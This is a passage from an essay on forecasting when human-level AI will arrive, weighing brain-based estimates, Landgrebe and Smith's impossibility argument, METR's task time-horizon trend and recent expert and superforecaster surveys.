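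Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the opposite criticism of brain-based forecasts, that they put AI too far away. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. His main objection is that two systems can do the same job with very different resources, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to what the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when somebody builds a 20-watt computer, and he saw no better reason to expect it when a computer reaches a certain number of operations.

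Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this hadn't happened by 2026, since progress had come mostly from more computing power and from steady improvements that a model like Cotra's can accommodate. But Yudkowsky's forecast of the date looks more accurate. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

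Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends a more modest use of such estimates, as limits on when AI could plausibly arrive, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Such limits are easier to defend than a median year, though they still depend on the growth rates.

Yudkowsky's complaint also weakens the critics' argument. If the brain's use of resources is a poor guide to what a machine needs, then discovering that neurons do more than researchers thought gives little reason to push back forecasts of AI.

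### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for an outright bar in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument. In a slightly shortened form it goes:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
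3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as, among other things, one whose behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and which can't be averaged over time without losing information. Past observations of such a system are not a representative sample of what it will do next, so a program can't learn to predict it from them. They apply this to conversation and conclude that no adequate training material for it could exist.

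Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, rejects the second step. He points out that most AI researchers want a machine that produces equally good results, whether or not it gets them as a brain does. He adds that there is no standard brain to emulate, since people's abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within their range.

He also thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much accuracy. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and the sensible comparison is the number of serious accidents. Finally, he notes that their case covers only known types of mathematical model and doesn't rule out others.

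This last reply is the weakest, because anyone can defend any project by appealing to mathematics that nobody has invented. The point about accuracy is much better, because two friends can talk all evening without being able to predict each other's next sentence, and it isn't clear why a machine would need to. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that mastering language is necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. Developers have since trained models on the sort of material they considered inadequate, and the models converse well. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery, but they would then have to say what a master of language can do that the models can't.

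### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares machines with working people and takes no account of brains. Its measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has a model try the same tasks several times each, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One can write such a curve as

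p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person takes, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance at a task that takes a person 2 hours and a 20 per cent chance at one that takes 32. Its 80 per cent horizon is then 2 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

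OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a model would manage month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) in early 2029. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, which would move the date to mid-2027. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), new estimates for 14 models on a larger set of tasks mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

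By May 2026, AI models were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against reading too much into shorter measurements. METR times experienced people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what someone who knows the job does in eight hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

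A lag would show up in comparisons between kinds of task. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and models were far behind at operating a computer by looking at its screen. It expects time horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten. The critics would predict some of that unevenness, because seeing and moving are among the abilities where models lag. But steady growth from a low starting point means a delay, since a barrier would have to stop the growth.

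### 2028 or 2050

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's trend to forecast when companies will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new figures. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly further forward, to earlier than the previous update had forecast.

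AI experts in a larger survey gave 2050 as their median forecast for when a commercial system would outperform professionals at non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports their answers from April and May alongside those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. To count, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

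The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that machines will surpass people before 2100. Assuming this does happen by then, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

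Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the forecasts answer different questions. A company could dispense with its programmers decades before AI outdid the best tax lawyers, editors and therapists. But the experts also seem to expect slower progress. They thought a model would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on that measure while the survey was open. At METR's original pace, with task length doubling every seven months, models would reach eight hours less than ten months later.

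Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she forecast AI's progress over the year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

### A cost already in the trend

None of these newer forecasts would change if the brain turned out to perform 10²¹ operations a second. If digital machines are at a disadvantage because they lack the brain's efficient analog processing, they have been all along, so METR's trend already includes the effect. The disadvantage would matter only if, as tasks got longer or less like programming, it grew faster than developers could compensate for it.

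The experts' question compares the machine's cost with a salary, which is far higher than what a brain's energy would cost as electricity. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the machine may cost $250. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $250 buys enough electricity to run a 2.5-megawatt computer for an hour, though it doesn't cover the computer's chips. Even the computing cluster that Mazviita Chirimuuta contrasts with the brain draws less power than that.

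If AI couldn't reach human-level intelligence without these features of the brain, the length of tasks it can complete would stop growing at some point, even with more computing and better training. The experts give a 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, which allows for such a limit, though war, regulation or a shortage of money could also account for that estimate.

METR has seen no slowdown so far, but growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. If horizons followed the usual S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about six months of work, then at 16 hours they would be growing only 1.6 per cent more slowly than with no ceiling. That difference is too small to detect, and METR's present tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.
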